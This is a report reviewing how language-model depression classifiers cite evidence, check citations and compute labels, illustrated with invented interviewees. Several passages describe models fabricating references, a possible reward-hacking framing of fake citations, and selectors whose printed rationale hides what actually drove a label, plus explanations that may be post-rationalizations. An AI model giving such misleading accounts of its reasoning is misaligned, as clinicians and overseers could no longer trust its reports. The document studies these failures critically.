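In the small group, these scores correspond to roughly seven wrong labels for direct prompting, five for plain retrieval and three for full RED. The score for plain retrieval seems to be a mistake, since the two class scores printed beside it average 83.5.

Full RED differs from the other methods in its cut-off as well as its steps. Zhang and colleagues found that its totals were low because the interviews often don't cover appetite or movement, so they lowered the cut-off from 10 to 8. Plain retrieval kept the usual cut-off, so the rise from 84.4 to 90.0 combines the effects of the social knowledge and the lower cut-off. They don't describe using a separate group of people to choose the new cut-off. A clinician who knows the usual rule would need to know about the change to interpret "total 8, depressed".

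A label can be correct even when some of the item scores it is based on are wrong. In the case study, RED correctly labeled a participant with a PHQ-8 score of 10 as depressed, but only four of its eight item scores matched his own answers.

### How a profile steers the search

RED's final step receives snippets, events and COKE entries rather than the full interview. The design is still not strictly evidence-only, because the profile comes from the full interview and shapes the questions used to retrieve the snippets.

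Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the retrieved snippets with passages that human annotators had marked as important. With ten snippets, the standard questions retrieved 69% of the marked passages and the personal questions retrieved 80%. The share of retrieved material that annotators had marked fell from 88% to 87%. So by the annotators' standard, the profile mostly improves the evidence a reader sees, but it had almost no effect on the labels, as the table shows.

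The same mechanism can also work against the person. Suppose Nora's profile reads "exhausted night worker, low mood". The personal question about interest might be "Since you started nights, have you stopped enjoying things?", and the closest snippet could well be the one in which her sister "can't enjoy anything any more". If the profile reads "night worker who sings in a choir", the question might be "Do you still look forward to choir?", and the search would find that she does. Both quotations are real and appear next to the right symptom. But in the first case the model has already summarized her as having a low mood, and that summary has helped to select the evidence for it. Readers can't see this from the printed snippets unless the system also prints the profile and the questions.

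It is also unclear how much of an interview RED leaves out, which matters to a checker because the selection could contain the whole transcript. Zhang and colleagues report splitting the transcripts into pieces of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and their interviews average about 1,400 to 1,500 tokens. An average interview would therefore have three pieces, and a search that returns ten would return all of it. Yet ten snippets missed a fifth or more of the marked passages, so the pieces in that test must have been smaller.

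### R-GCRED: from quotations to numbers to a label

*R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) uses a language model to extract evidence and a separate, much smaller network to compute the label.

R-GCRED first splits an interview into the participant's turns and discards the interviewer's words. Its knowledge base contains an entry for each symptom, much like the invented entry on fatigue in the previous section. For each turn, a cosine search fetches the five closest entries. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, then receives the turn and the five entries, with instructions to extract evidence and not to diagnose. For each entry it returns the following:

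- the symptom's identifier;
- a direction: the turn supports the symptom, contradicts it or is neutral;
- an intensity of 0, 1 or 2;
- a quotation of at most 25 words;
- a short reason.

Nora's turn could yield "I'm exhausted all the time" as evidence for fatigue at intensity 2 and "I look forward to that all week" as evidence against loss of interest.

An item counts only if it passes four checks. Its symptom must be one of the five retrieved, its direction and intensity must have permitted values, its quotation must be traceable to the turn, and the quoted text must support what the item asserts. The entry's own definition never counts as evidence about the person.

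A program can carry out the first three checks mechanically, and the quotation from Nora's sister would pass all three. Only the fourth could reject it, and only if whoever or whatever performs that check considers the words "My sister says" just before the quotation. Saidi and Almulla do not say whether a language model, another program or a person performs it. They report that the checks together cut the share of unsupported symptom claims from 7.6% to 1.9%. However, the table with these figures has "Expected" in its title, as do two others in the paper, so it is unclear whether the figures are measurements or projections.

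The system then turns the accepted items into numbers. For each symptom, it counts the supporting items, averages their intensity, calculates the share of turns in which the symptom appears and records whether the evidence conflicts. The software description adds a fifth number, the amount of evidence. A network takes these numbers and outputs a probability of depression and an estimated PHQ-8 score. The network does not receive the quotations themselves, so "I'm exhausted all the time" affects the label only through the symptom, direction and intensity that GPT-4.1 assigned to it.

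The paper's equations show this step as a simple weighted sum, which a reader could redo by hand. However, Saidi and Almulla describe building a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. This network still receives only the evidence numbers, so the evidence-only guarantee holds, but nobody can work out by hand how much one quotation contributed.

The system also calibrates its probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the people given a probability of 0.8 are in the depressed group. To do this, it divides the network's raw score by a single number, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The system can also abstain. It runs the network 30 times with parts of it randomly switched off, and if the results vary too much, or if there is too little evidence, it returns "insufficient evidence" instead of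 a recommendation. It did so in 8.7% of cases.

### What the R-GCRED results support

Saidi and Almulla divided all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants into five groups and tested the system on each group after training it on the other four. In the table below, AUC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen non-depressed one, and sensitivity is the share of depressed people it detects.

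| Method | Macro-F1 | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model for the label | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Extracted evidence with logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| MentalRoBERTa, trained on mental-health text | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| R-GCRED | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Only 57 of the 189 participants count as depressed, so the gap in sensitivity between R-GCRED and prompting amounts to about four people. The results tables include no margins of error. The result is encouraging because it suggests that a classifier can compute its label from evidence readers can inspect without losing accuracy, but the methods could easily rank differently in another sample of the same size.

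Saidi and Almulla used even fewer people for calibration. In each round, they set the temperature with 20 participants, six of them depressed, and used the same 20 to decide when to stop training. They report an average gap of 3.8 percentage points between predicted and actual rates, compared with 12.1 for prompting. If they sorted the 189 participants into ten groups of about 19, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated system a gap of around six or seven points. The 3.8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that a printed "0.83" means an 83% probability for a new person.

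Two psychologists, one of them a co-author of the paper, and a psychiatrist also checked the evidence. Each rated the same 120 pairs of source text and extracted evidence from 1 to 5. The pairs were chosen to include negated, ambiguous and contradictory passages. The average rating was 4.20 for whether the source text supported the evidence, 4.10 for clinical usefulness, 4.04 for whether the model had chosen the right symptom, and 3.84 for whether the direction and intensity were appropriate. The experts agreed least with one another about direction and intensity.

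These are decent ratings, but the weakest one is for the numbers that the network uses. An expert can confirm that Nora said she was exhausted and still think the intensity should be 1, and the label depends on the intensity. The four criteria also covered only what the model had extracted, not anything it might have overlooked elsewhere in the interview.

Saidi and Almulla also note that the knowledge base may lack expressions used by some groups and cultures, and that the checks can miss negation and implied meaning. They describe the work as a test on existing collections, not as evidence that the system is ready for clinical use.

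### A label that a reader can recompute

A simpler evidence-only system replaces the network with a formula. For another invented participant, Omar, a language model extracts three quotations from his interview and rates each from 0 to 2. The developers have already used earlier participants' questionnaire scores to fit a weight for each symptom.

| Symptom | Quotation | Intensity | Weight | Contribution |
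|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | "I've felt low every day since March" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Poor sleep | "I wake at four a couple of times a week" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss of interest | "I skip football some weeks now" | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula adds the contributions to a starting value of −2:

$$s=-2+0.9\times 2+0.7\times 1+1.1\times 1=1.6$$

It then converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1:

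$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.6}}\approx 0.83$$

If the system prints "likely depressed" when the probability is 0.5 or above, Omar gets that label. A reader who doubts a quotation can set its intensity to 0 and recalculate the score. Without loss of interest, the score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the label stays. Without low mood, the score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the label changes. Loss of interest has the largest weight, but low mood adds more to Omar's score because its intensity is 2.

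None of this requires testing the language model. The formula contains everything the last step used, so the printed contributions are the actual contributions.

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) describes a real system with this kind of last step. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers 23 questions about a DAIC-WOZ interview, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight concern the PHQ-8 symptoms, five concern language, such as how negative the person sounds, and ten concern habits of thought, such as expecting the worst. A linear regression then turns the answers into a PHQ-8 score. The regression is a weighted sum like Omar's, but without the final conversion.

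On 46 people whom Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, the estimates were off by 2.91 points on average. Asking the model a single question about overall severity, and fitting that answer to the PHQ-8 in the same way, gave an average error of 3.51. On a second set of 86 interviews, the errors were 2.86 and 3.87. In the PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues, scoring the parts separately made the estimates worse. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, learned each part's weight from data, which may have reduced the influence of noisy answers. Their regression also did better than a more complex, nonlinear method they tried on the same answers, so a formula that people can follow may lose little accuracy.

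But the formula explains only what happens after the ratings. The prompt contains the entire interview and ends with "Return only the score", so the model gives each rating without a quotation or a reason. A reader of such a printout could see that "sleep: 7" raised the score and by how much, but not which of the person's words led to the 7. Seven of the eight symptom ratings correlated with the participants' own answers to the matching PHQ-8 items. The exception was slowed or restless movement, which is hard to detect in a transcript. On the question about self-focused language, the model gave 137 of 140 people an 8. Lee and colleagues did not have clinicians check the ratings.

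### Hidden influence through the choice of evidence

Omar's printout has quotations, so it avoids that problem, but it doesn't explain the ratings. If the model had rated his low mood 1 instead of 2, the probability would have been 0.67. If it had also decided that skipping football some weeks didn't amount to loss of interest, the probability would have been 0.40 and the label would have changed. Both readings are defensible, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

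Now suppose Omar mentioned early in the interview that a doctor had diagnosed him with depression ten years ago. The diagnosis isn't in the table, but it could have led the model to rate "I've felt low every day since March" as 2, when it would have rated the sentence 1 from someone with no such history. The diagnosis would then have raised the probability from 0.67 to 0.83 without appearing anywhere in the calculation, which would still look complete and accurate to a reader.

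This worry is realistic because past diagnoses come up in these interviews. The second passage that *HiMA-MDD* cites for depressed mood includes the participant's remark that it is something "I've been diagnosed with for sure". The participant in RED's case study also had a past diagnosis, and Zhang and colleagues remark that many systems would have given him the full 3 points for low mood because of it. RED gave him 1 because he had sought help and improved. A diagnosis can be a legitimate reason for a higher rating, but a reader can dispute that reason only if the system prints it.

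The choice of quotations can hide an influence in the same way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a "dominant selector", an extraction step that in effect decides the label from one part of the text, then passes a different part to the final classifier that will lead it to the same label. In the paper's example, the word "Iran" drives a negative prediction, but the selector passes the word "disappointed" to the classifier. The classifier does use "disappointed", so the explanation is faithful to that last step, but a reader would not suspect that a country's name was responsible for the prediction.

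FRESH allows the label to be computed before the evidence is selected, since its importance scores come from a model that has learned to predict the label from the full text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily explain why it selected a particular extract. Their test with human readers also shows that a convincing extract proves little. People who saw only the best unbroken FRESH extract of a movie review guessed the review's verdict correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a randomly chosen stretch of the same length. Many different parts of a text can support the same label, so a selector that starts from a label will usually find a suitable extract.

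Selection can even make uninformative text predictive of the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that train the selector and the final classifier together. In one example, the selector's only evidence for a positive verdict on a beer's appearance was a full stop. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones, the classifier can learn that a full stop means "positive".

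Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review without regard to the verdict, then trained a classifier on these excerpts. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, which suggests that they contained little information about the verdict. The 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so testing on new people would expose some of these false signals.

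A prompted language model that extracts evidence is not trained together with the final classifier, so the two cannot develop a private code in this way. But the final classifier still learns from patterns in the extractor's output. If GPT-4.1 tended to extract more quotations from people who talk at length, and talkativeness was correlated with depression in the training interviews, R-GCRED's network could learn to use the number of quotations as a sign of talkativeness.

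Developers can narrow the hidden route by limiting what the extractor receives. RED's profile and the ratings in the study by Lee and colleagues draw on the whole interview, so anything in it can affect any score. R-GCRED sends GPT-4.1 only one turn at a time, with the retrieved entries. If Omar mentions his old diagnosis in one turn and his low mood in another, the diagnosis can't affect the rating of the low mood, but it could if he mentioned both in the same turn.

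The drawback of this restriction is that people rarely make complete statements in every turn. If the interviewer asks, "Do you still enjoy the things you used to?" and the participant answers, "Not really", R-GCRED keeps only "Not really", which is not evidence of anything without the question. Saidi and Almulla had a good reason to remove the interviewer's words, since a classifier can learn to rely on the questions instead of the answers. An extractor given the whole conversation could use the question to interpret the answer, but everything else in the conversation could then affect the rating too.

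Swapping the extractor is another way to test its role. Saidi and Almulla list results for R-GCRED with four different language models, and macro-F1 ranges only from 0.81 to 0.84, though this table is also marked "Expected". Even with similar accuracy, two extractors could give Omar the same label from different quotations, or from the same quotations with different intensities. Saidi and Almulla do not compare the extractors' choices person by person, but a developer could easily do so and print a warning wherever the extractors disagree.

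*Towards Explainable Depression Detection* describes another way to compute the label from the evidence shown. The system measures how far a user's profile lies from prototype users and symptom clusters, and classifies the user by those distances. The paper reports an average F1 of 94% across five collections of social-media posts. As with Omar's formula, a reader can see which quantities produced the label. But the distances come from an embedding model, and it is as hard to explain why that model placed one person's posts near "fatigue" as why a language model rated a sentence 2.

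## Whether the cited text supports the explanation

Omar's formula would give the same total if one of the quotations described his brother. So a reader who knows how a system computed a label still has to check whether each cited text supports the statement attached to it, a property called citation correctness. Checking it takes four steps, each harder than the last: finding the source, matching the quotation, deciding whether the passage supports the sentence, and deciding whether the criterion applies to this person.

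### Finding the source and matching the words

Language models sometimes invent sources when they cite from memory. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders without retrieval and looked up all 176 references. They could not trace 35 of them to any publication. The share was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. Of the 33 untraceable references that came with a DOI (a permanent link to an article), 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so a quick check could miss them.

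A classifier that can cite only its own knowledge base mostly avoids this problem, because a program can reject any citation to an entry that isn't in the knowledge base. Citations to the wider literature are much harder to check automatically. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not determine whether a real work supported the claim.

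A program can check a quotation by string comparison, but for a spoken interview it compares the quotation with a transcript, which may differ from what the person said. Kaliosis and colleagues transcribed their recordings with speech-recognition software and warn that such software can drop words, invent text or miss a negation. If it turned "I can't say I'm sad" into "I can say I'm sad", the quotation would still match the transcript, and someone would have to check the recording to find the mistake.

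### From a passage to a sentence

A passage entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the passage is. Nora's statement "I'm exhausted all the time" entails that she feels tired, but not that she has felt tired since the spring.

An automated entailment check usually splits the explanation into single claims, pairs each with its cited passage and has a language model judge each pair. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model chooses between "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence", and also rates each passage separately. A program then accepts "supported" only if the model rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and marked the evidence as covering what the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must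 be "conflicting evidence".

That last rule could catch the claim that Nora has lost interest in things, since she looks forward to choir all week, but only if the checker receives the sentence about choir as well as the quotation printed in the explanation. The design also has a rule that triggers a second check of who said what and when if a claim contains words such as "said" or "according to". This rule would miss Nora's case, because "My sister says" appears in the transcript but the claim "Nora has lost interest" contains no such word.

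It is much easier for a cited text to be on topic than to support the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. They tested eight language models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. The models' F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for relevance and from 0.65 to 0.75 for support. The differences in support scores were within the margin of error, so more expensive judges were not reliably better.

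*VeriFact* (2025) reports better results for a system that checks statements in summaries of health records. On summaries written by a language model, its verdicts matched those of clinicians for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%. Much of the difference from the test by Leung and colleagues is probably due to the material. The model had written the summaries from the same records that the checker used, so most statements were supported, compared with only 18% in Leung's test. Classifiers' explanations are probably more like the summaries than like the material in that test. But a checker needs to catch the unsupported statements, and when these are rare, high overall agreement is weak evidence that it does.

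Automated checks seem better at detecting faulty claims than at identifying what is wrong with them. *GANDR* (2026) compares an automated audit of legal answers with the judgments of two people. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that the people found faulty, and 80% of its flags were justified. When it also had to say whether a claim was partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source, it agreed with them on only 46% of claims. It is known to be weak on claims of absence, because there may be no passage to cite. One example is "Nora reports no change in appetite". Nora never mentions appetite, so no quotation could support the claim, and checking quotations alone can't distinguish her silence from a denial.

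Asking narrower questions first may help a model check whether a quotation supports an explanation. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) found in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* that leading models were right only 52% of the time when asked directly whether a mental-health chatbot's reply contained an error. They then had a model rate narrower features, such as how much hedging a reply contained, and trained ordinary classifiers on the ratings. These classifiers reached an F1 of 0.72 for invented content on their own data and 0.85 on a public collection. The study did not involve citations, but a support check could be split up in the same way. Before judging a quotation, the checker could answer whom it describes, whether the speaker affirms or denies the symptom, how sure the speaker is and how long the symptom lasted.

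### Negation, hedging, duration and metaphor

Those questions correspond to the most common ways a quotation can contain the right words and still not support the claim. The remarks below are invented, except for those already given to Nora.

| Remark | Claim a careless check might accept | What the remark supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't say I've lost interest in things" | Loss of interest | The person denies it |
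| "Maybe I'm a bit down, I don't know" | Depressed mood | Possible low mood |
| "I felt pretty useless for a couple of days" | Feelings of worthlessness nearly every day | Two days or so of low self-worth |
| "I'm dead by Friday" | Thoughts of death | Tiredness at the end of the week |

Papers disagree about how well language models handle negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) states that the difficulties of older models persist in current ones. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the strongest models mostly handled negation well, although GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three patterns of argument when given no examples. A strong model will probably interpret a plain "I haven't lost interest" correctly, but smaller models are less dependable.

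The damage can also happen during retrieval, before the model receives any text. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, notes that ordinary retrieval over hospital notes can confuse "patient denies" with "patient has". He labels every stored fact as, for example, present, absent, possible or part of the family history, then selects facts according to the type of question. On 362 questions, this raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points over ordinary similarity search. Labels alone did not improve overall accuracy. The result is tentative, since an audit found faults in 56% of the automatically generated reference answers. In eight cases, the answer key attributed a relative's illness to the patient, the same mistake as with Nora's sister.

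Hedged remarks lead to overstated explanations. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which is about citations in scientific papers, treats a claim that goes somewhat beyond its source as a minor error. In screening, the same error can decide the label. Nora's total is exactly 10, so one overstated point is enough to put her above the cut-off.

Whether a quotation about duration supports an explanation depends on the rule being applied. "A couple of days" falls in the PHQ-8's range for "several days", so Nora's one point for low self-worth is correct. DSM-5 requires feelings of worthlessness nearly every day, which the same words don't meet. A checker has to convert vague expressions into numbers of days and compare them with the right threshold. In *TIME* (2025), the reasoning model o3-mini answered at most 63% of questions correctly when comparing the lengths of events in news articles.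 Newer models presumably do better, but people in interviews date things less carefully than journalists.

Researchers test whether a model understands metaphor by giving it a figurative sentence and asking whether a literal version follows from it. According to *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), some earlier studies found models better than chance but worse than people, while others found them accurate. A model is unlikely to misread a stock phrase such as "running on empty", but the risk is greater with an expression that a person makes up or that is common only in their community.

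### A true quotation, a correct criterion and an unsupported inference

Suppose a checker handles all of this correctly. It can still miss what is wrong with Nora's fatigue, which the explanation supports with an accurate quotation about herself and an accurate line from the diagnostic criteria. The implied argument runs:

1. Nora is exhausted all the time.
2. Fatigue nearly every day is a symptom of a major depressive episode.
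3. Therefore Nora's exhaustion is a symptom of depression.

Each of the first two statements has a source that supports it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because Nora's move to the night shift could explain her exhaustion just as well. A hospital-record task included in *BRIDGE* (2025) would call her exhaustion "conditional" if she has it only under certain circumstances, such as working nights. To rule that out, a checker would need to know whether Nora was already exhausted before she changed shifts, or whether she stays exhausted after a week of proper sleep, and the transcript contains neither fact.

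The seriousness of the fault depends on what the explanation asserts. "Three PHQ-8 points for fatigue" is supported, because the questionnaire is scored regardless of cause. "Fatigue, which can occur in depression" is also supported, though it gives little information about Nora. "Depressive fatigue" is not supported, because it attributes her fatigue to depression. Developers could prevent some of these errors by having the model print the weaker statement unless the transcript rules out any obvious alternative cause.

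Models can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a symptom too easily. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave language models 555 interviews with reference diagnoses based on the SCID, a structured interview that clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. Mentions of trouble functioning in daily life made a positive label more likely, and mentions of protective circumstances made one less likely, even when there was evidence of symptoms. Nora's choir is good evidence that she still enjoys things but no evidence that she is rested, so a model that discounted her fatigue because of it would also be drawing an unsupported inference.

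### Human judgments of 359 claims

The PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues has some of the best evidence on how often a model's explanations go wrong in these ways. They took explanations that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had written for 50 transcripts and had GPT-5 split them into 359 claims, leaving out the scores. Three trained graduate students read each claim alongside the full transcript and the predicted score. They judged whether the patient's language supported the claim and whether the model's inference was correct.

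| Question | Majority verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient's language support the claim? | Yes, directly mentioned | 88.9% |
| | Yes, by reasonable inference | 6.4% |
| | No | 3.6% |
| | No majority | 1.1% |
| Is the model's inference correct? | Yes | 88.6% |
| | No | 11.4% |

The transcript supported 95.3% of the claims, which is a good result for a 2024 model. But the majority of annotators rejected about 41 inferences, and only about 17 claims lacked a majority verdict of support. At least 24 claims must therefore have combined the patient's actual words with an inference that the annotators considered wrong. Nora's fatigue is the same kind of case. One of the researchers' printed examples is the claim that a person mentions memory and concentration problems that "could be related to PTSD". The participants were 58 years old on average, and such problems have many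 other causes.

Reporting results as percentages of claims also makes explanations look safer than they are. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), which tests citations in medical answers, distinguishes the share of statements that are supported from the share of responses in which every statement is supported. Here, explanations averaged about seven claims each, with about four rejected inferences for every five explanations. Some explanations may have contained several rejected inferences, so the share with at least one is unknown but could be large.

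The annotators disagreed more than the majority verdicts suggest. For 9.2% of claims, at least one annotator judged the claim unsupported, and for 18.9% of inferences, at least one judged the inference incorrect. Any two annotators agreed about whether a claim was supported 94.8% of the time, but when nearly every answer is "yes", people will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.42 for support and 0.58 for the correctness of inferences.

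The three annotators also judged whether the model had rated the severity too low, too high or about right. Alpha was 0.038, so they agreed hardly more than by chance, and the researchers dropped the question from their analysis. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check points as well as symptoms, because severity determines the score. Trained readers can largely agree that a person described avoiding crowds, but not on whether the model was right to call it severe.

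Kaliosis and colleagues call this an analysis of faithfulness. In this report's terms, it measures support, because the annotators compared the explanations with the transcripts and nobody tested what had produced the scores. The researchers state that their study does not address how models arrive at their predictions. The claims could therefore be post-rationalizations, even if the transcripts support them well. Like the expert ratings of R-GCRED's evidence, the annotation didn't cover anything the model had left out.

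### Scoring explanations against a graph of DSM-5

*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic substitute for human annotation, which is too slow for routine use. In the first stage, a language model analyzes a conversation between a patient and a clinician in a fixed series of steps. It extracts the symptoms, finds the three best-matching disorders in a graph of DSM-5, checks the criteria for each and then what would exclude it, and gives a diagnosis with reasons. The second stage scores those reasons in two ways.

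The knowledge attribution score compares single claims with statements in the graph, such as "major depressive disorder has symptom depressed mood". A claim gets 2 if the graph supports it, 1 if it goes beyond the graph, 0 if the graph has nothing on it and −1 if the graph contradicts it. The system multiplies this number, *c*, by a measure of how closely the claim matches the graph's wording and medical terms, *m*. It then adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

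$$\text{KAS}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i c_i m_i}}$$

The logic consistency score (LCS) concerns the argument as a whole: whether there are enough symptoms, whether a core symptom is among them and whether anything excludes the diagnosis. It runs from 0, for reasoning that contradicts DSM-5, to 3, for fully correct logic and a correct conclusion. The combined score gives the claims three quarters of the weight:

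$$\text{DCS}=0.75\times\text{KAS}+0.25\times\frac{\text{LCS}}{3}$$

The formula for claims gives high scores too easily. Three supported claims, each with a match of 0.7, add up to 4.2, which gives a score of 0.985. Adding a fourth claim that contradicts DSM-5, with the same match, lowers the score only to 0.971. An explanation with no support in the graph still gets 0.5. This may be why the claim score averaged 0.94 on its own, while the logic score, rescaled to a maximum of 1, averaged 0.57.

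The bigger limitation for a checker is that the graph contains DSM-5 but nothing about the patient. "Nora has lost pleasure in things, a symptom of major depression" matches the graph well, although her sister was the one who lost it. The logic score does better here because a major depressive episode requires five symptoms and Nora's explanation names four, so that diagnosis would fail even if every symptom were real. In the paper's example of a bad diagnosis, the model had also found just four symptoms, none of them a core symptom, and the logic score was 0, but the claim score was still 0.58. The printed combined score of 0.291 is half of that, so this example seems to use equal weights rather than the stated ones, which would give 0.44.

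Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 1,339 conversations. The table compares a direct prompt with the guided procedure.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, guided | Combined score, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| MedLlama | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

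"Accuracy" means agreement with labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which applied DSM-5 criteria to the symptoms that experts had marked. The guided procedure helped every model, though sometimes only slightly. Correct diagnoses also tended to get higher combined scores than incorrect ones. But Gemini and MedLlama have the same average score, 0.77, even though their accuracies differ by 20 points, so equally high scores are a poor reason to trust two models' explanations equally.

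### Explanations next to experts' own selections

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025) compares explanations with evidence in the person's own writing. Mental health professionals read 1,017 social-media posts, highlighted the phrases that indicated depression and chose from a list of 12 symptoms. Three language models then explained the same posts.

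| Model and prompt | Experts' phrases included | Symptom F1 | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 62% | 0.55 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 58% | 0.59 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 46% | 0.59 | 4.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 45% | 0.59 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 57% | 0.63 | 4.93 |

The explanations left out between 38% and 55% of the phrases that the experts had highlighted, and they often named different symptoms from the ones the experts chose. GPT-4.1 still gave them nearly perfect coherence scores, even though its instructions asked whether the explanation "clearly and correctly" tied phrases to symptoms. The scores therefore give readers almost no help in deciding which explanations to doubt.

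Models can cite the same quotation as evidence of different symptoms. In one post, the writer says, "now i can barely function at all", a phrase the experts highlighted. GPT-4.1 cited it for both fatigue and loss of interest, Claude for fatigue, and Gemini for fatigue or slowed movement. For this post, the experts chose changes in appetite, worthlessness, poor concentration, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness, but none of the symptoms the models cited the phrase for.

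The experts' choices are open to dispute. Someone who can barely function may well be exhausted, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya acknowledge that such annotation is subjective. They also identified the symptoms in each explanation by keywords, which is crude. The low scores therefore reflect both real errors and defensible differences of opinion, and the dataset isn't enough to fully separate them.

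### Knowing the criteria and applying them

Do models misapply criteria because they don't know them? *MENTALBENCH* (2026) suggests that this is rarely the main problem. Its authors worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders into a graph, then generated 24,750 artificial cases of four types:

- complete cases, written like a medical chart;
- incomplete cases, in which patients describe themselves in everyday language and leave things out;
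- ambiguous cases, which fit two disorders equally well, so that the right answer is to name both;
- resolvable cases, which also have overlapping symptoms but include the detail that decides between the disorders.

Each case came with four possible diagnoses. For the ambiguous and resolvable cases, the prompt told the model to choose one or more, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

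| Model | Complete | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9 | 80.8 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 |

When the chart was complete, even the small Qwen model usually found the right diagnosis. Missing information lowered scores by an average of 10.6 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, but by only 3.7 for larger ones, so the paper's statement that performance collapses on patients' own accounts is too strong for the larger models.

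Ambiguity hurt the models' performance far more. The proprietary models tended to commit to one diagnosis when the evidence was consistent with two, while many of the open models kept both even when a detail in the case ruled one out. That detail was often about time. For instance, models had trouble telling persistent depressive disorder, which lasts for years, from major depression.

When the prompt for the resolvable cases asked for exactly one diagnosis, all the models tested did well. The authors conclude that models have the clinical knowledge but can't judge how many diagnoses the evidence allows. That is reasonable, although the instruction reveals part of the answer. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in questions about clinical trials, where six models had the facts they needed and still drew the wrong conclusions. All these models date from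 2025 or earlier, and artificial cases with four options differ greatly from an interview, so the exact figures won't apply to a current classifier.

If models have already learned the criteria, retrieving a definition adds little, which fits the small and inconsistent gains in accuracy described earlier. How a model uses the criteria may matter more. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the direct prompt also contained DSM-5 criteria, so the improvement came from having the model work through them in order.

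The results are also relevant to choosing which passages to retrieve. A similarity search for "exhausted" returns the definition of fatigue, but nobody disputes that Nora is fatigued. The graph behind *MENTALBENCH* also stores rules for choosing between disorders, each with the situation in which it applies and the fact that decides between them. DSM-5 has a separate diagnosis for sleep problems caused by shift work. If a knowledge base included a rule for distinguishing that diagnosis from depression, the explanation could show the rule next to Nora's words, along with the question the interviewer never asked about whether she was this tired before she moved to nights.

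## Whether the cited passage influenced the label

Nora's explanation quotes a line about fatigue from the diagnostic criteria. A reader can confirm that the line appears in the criteria and concerns a symptom she described, but the system might have printed "likely depressed" without it. Only a test of the system can show whether the line affected the label.

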